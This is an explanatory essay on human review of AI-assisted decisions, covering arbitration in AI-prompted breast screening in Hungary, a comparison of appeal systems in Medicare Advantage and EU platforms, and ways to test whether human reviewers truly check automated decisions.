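In breast screening, a disagreement between the two radiologists who read a mammogram can go to arbitration without the patient having to object. A third radiologist or a small panel then decides whether to recall her for more tests. Arbitration can also settle disagreements between a doctor and an AI system.

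*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of one version of AI-prompted review at screening centres in Hungary. Two radiologists first read each mammogram as usual. If they cleared it but the software flagged it as suspicious, another radiologist reviewed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

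Across three phases of the project, these extra readings covered 7% to 11% of examinations. For every 1,000 women screened, they led to 1.6 to 3 additional recalls and the detection of 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers. The radiologist therefore overruled the original readers in only a few of every 100 disputed cases, but those reversals often found cancer. Radiologists in the MASAI trial also rejected many of the software's strongest warnings.

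These results are promising, though several of the researchers worked for the software's developer and there was no randomised comparison group. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm. The extra check could find cancers that the radiologists had missed, but it couldn't correct their decisions to recall healthy women.

Arbitration is fairer than a system of appeals because it doesn't depend on the patient's knowledge, health or persistence. But it happens only when there is a disagreement. If the software and both radiologists miss the same tumour, nobody looks again, so a clinic also needs random checks or a later count of missed cancers.

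Many other clinical uses of AI have no arbiter. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI-drafted report normally changes it and signs. This is quick and keeps responsibility clear, but if the draft was right and the radiologist wrong, the error may go unnoticed. For serious findings, a hospital could keep the original draft and have a colleague review any major difference before the report goes out.

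| | Who starts the review | Effect of the decision meanwhile | Who decides | How often the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, refused treatment | Patient or doctor | Refusal stands | The insurer first | 80.7% of appeals |
| EU platform complaint | User | Removal usually stands | The platform | About 30% of complaints |
| EU out-of-court dispute | User | Removal usually stands | A certified outside body, without binding force | 52% of closed cases |
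| Extra reading in Hungary | Automatic | No final result yet | Another radiologist | A few percent of disputed scans |

The rates in the last column measure different things and shouldn't be ranked against each other. Hungary's rate is low because the software flagged many healthy women, while Medicare Advantage's is high because there were few appeals and they were probably strong.

### Testing whether the review is real

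A formal right to human review is worth little if the reviewer simply repeats the software's answer. Data-protection authorities in the EU have said since 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 with token human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The court found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

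Reviewer independence is the easiest part of an appeal for companies and regulators to check on paper. A reviewer who made the original decision, or whose bonus depends on refusals, has an obvious reason to uphold it. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the refusals that people appeal, so employees can overrule their own company. An outside doctor could re-examine a random sample of the refusals they upheld to find out whether they overrule it often enough.

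A very short time per case is a warning sign that human review may be superficial. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which is too little time to open a patient's file. Platforms have a similar problem because they receive so many complaints. Having a person spend one minute on each of the 165 million complaints would take 2.75 million hours, or about 1,650 people working for a year. The Digital Services Act requires that decisions on complaints be "not solely" automated, which arguably lets a platform use software for most of the work under staff supervision, though users may expect something more thorough.

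Automation bias may lead reviewers who see the AI's answer first to anchor on it. An insurer could test for this by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random half of its appeals. If reviewers upheld 70% of refusals when they saw the recommendation and 50% when they didn't, it would be influencing one decision in five. The experiment wouldn't show which group was right more often, so someone would still have to check a sample from each. Reviewers sometimes need to see the AI's reasoning, for instance to spot that it used another patient's scan, but they can look at it after recording their own view.

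Authority is the hardest to judge from outside, because pressure from managers doesn't appear in the written procedure. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT that UnitedHealth managers set employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours, so an employee held to that figure for each patient couldn't add a day, whatever the medical records showed. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, employees could extend some stays, but only by shortening others.

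If STAT's account is right, those employees were formally allowed to disagree but had a strong reason not to. The internal records in the nH Predict case could help settle whether that account is accurate. The clearest evidence would be how managers responded when a stay ran past the projection, and whether they responded the same way when one ended early.
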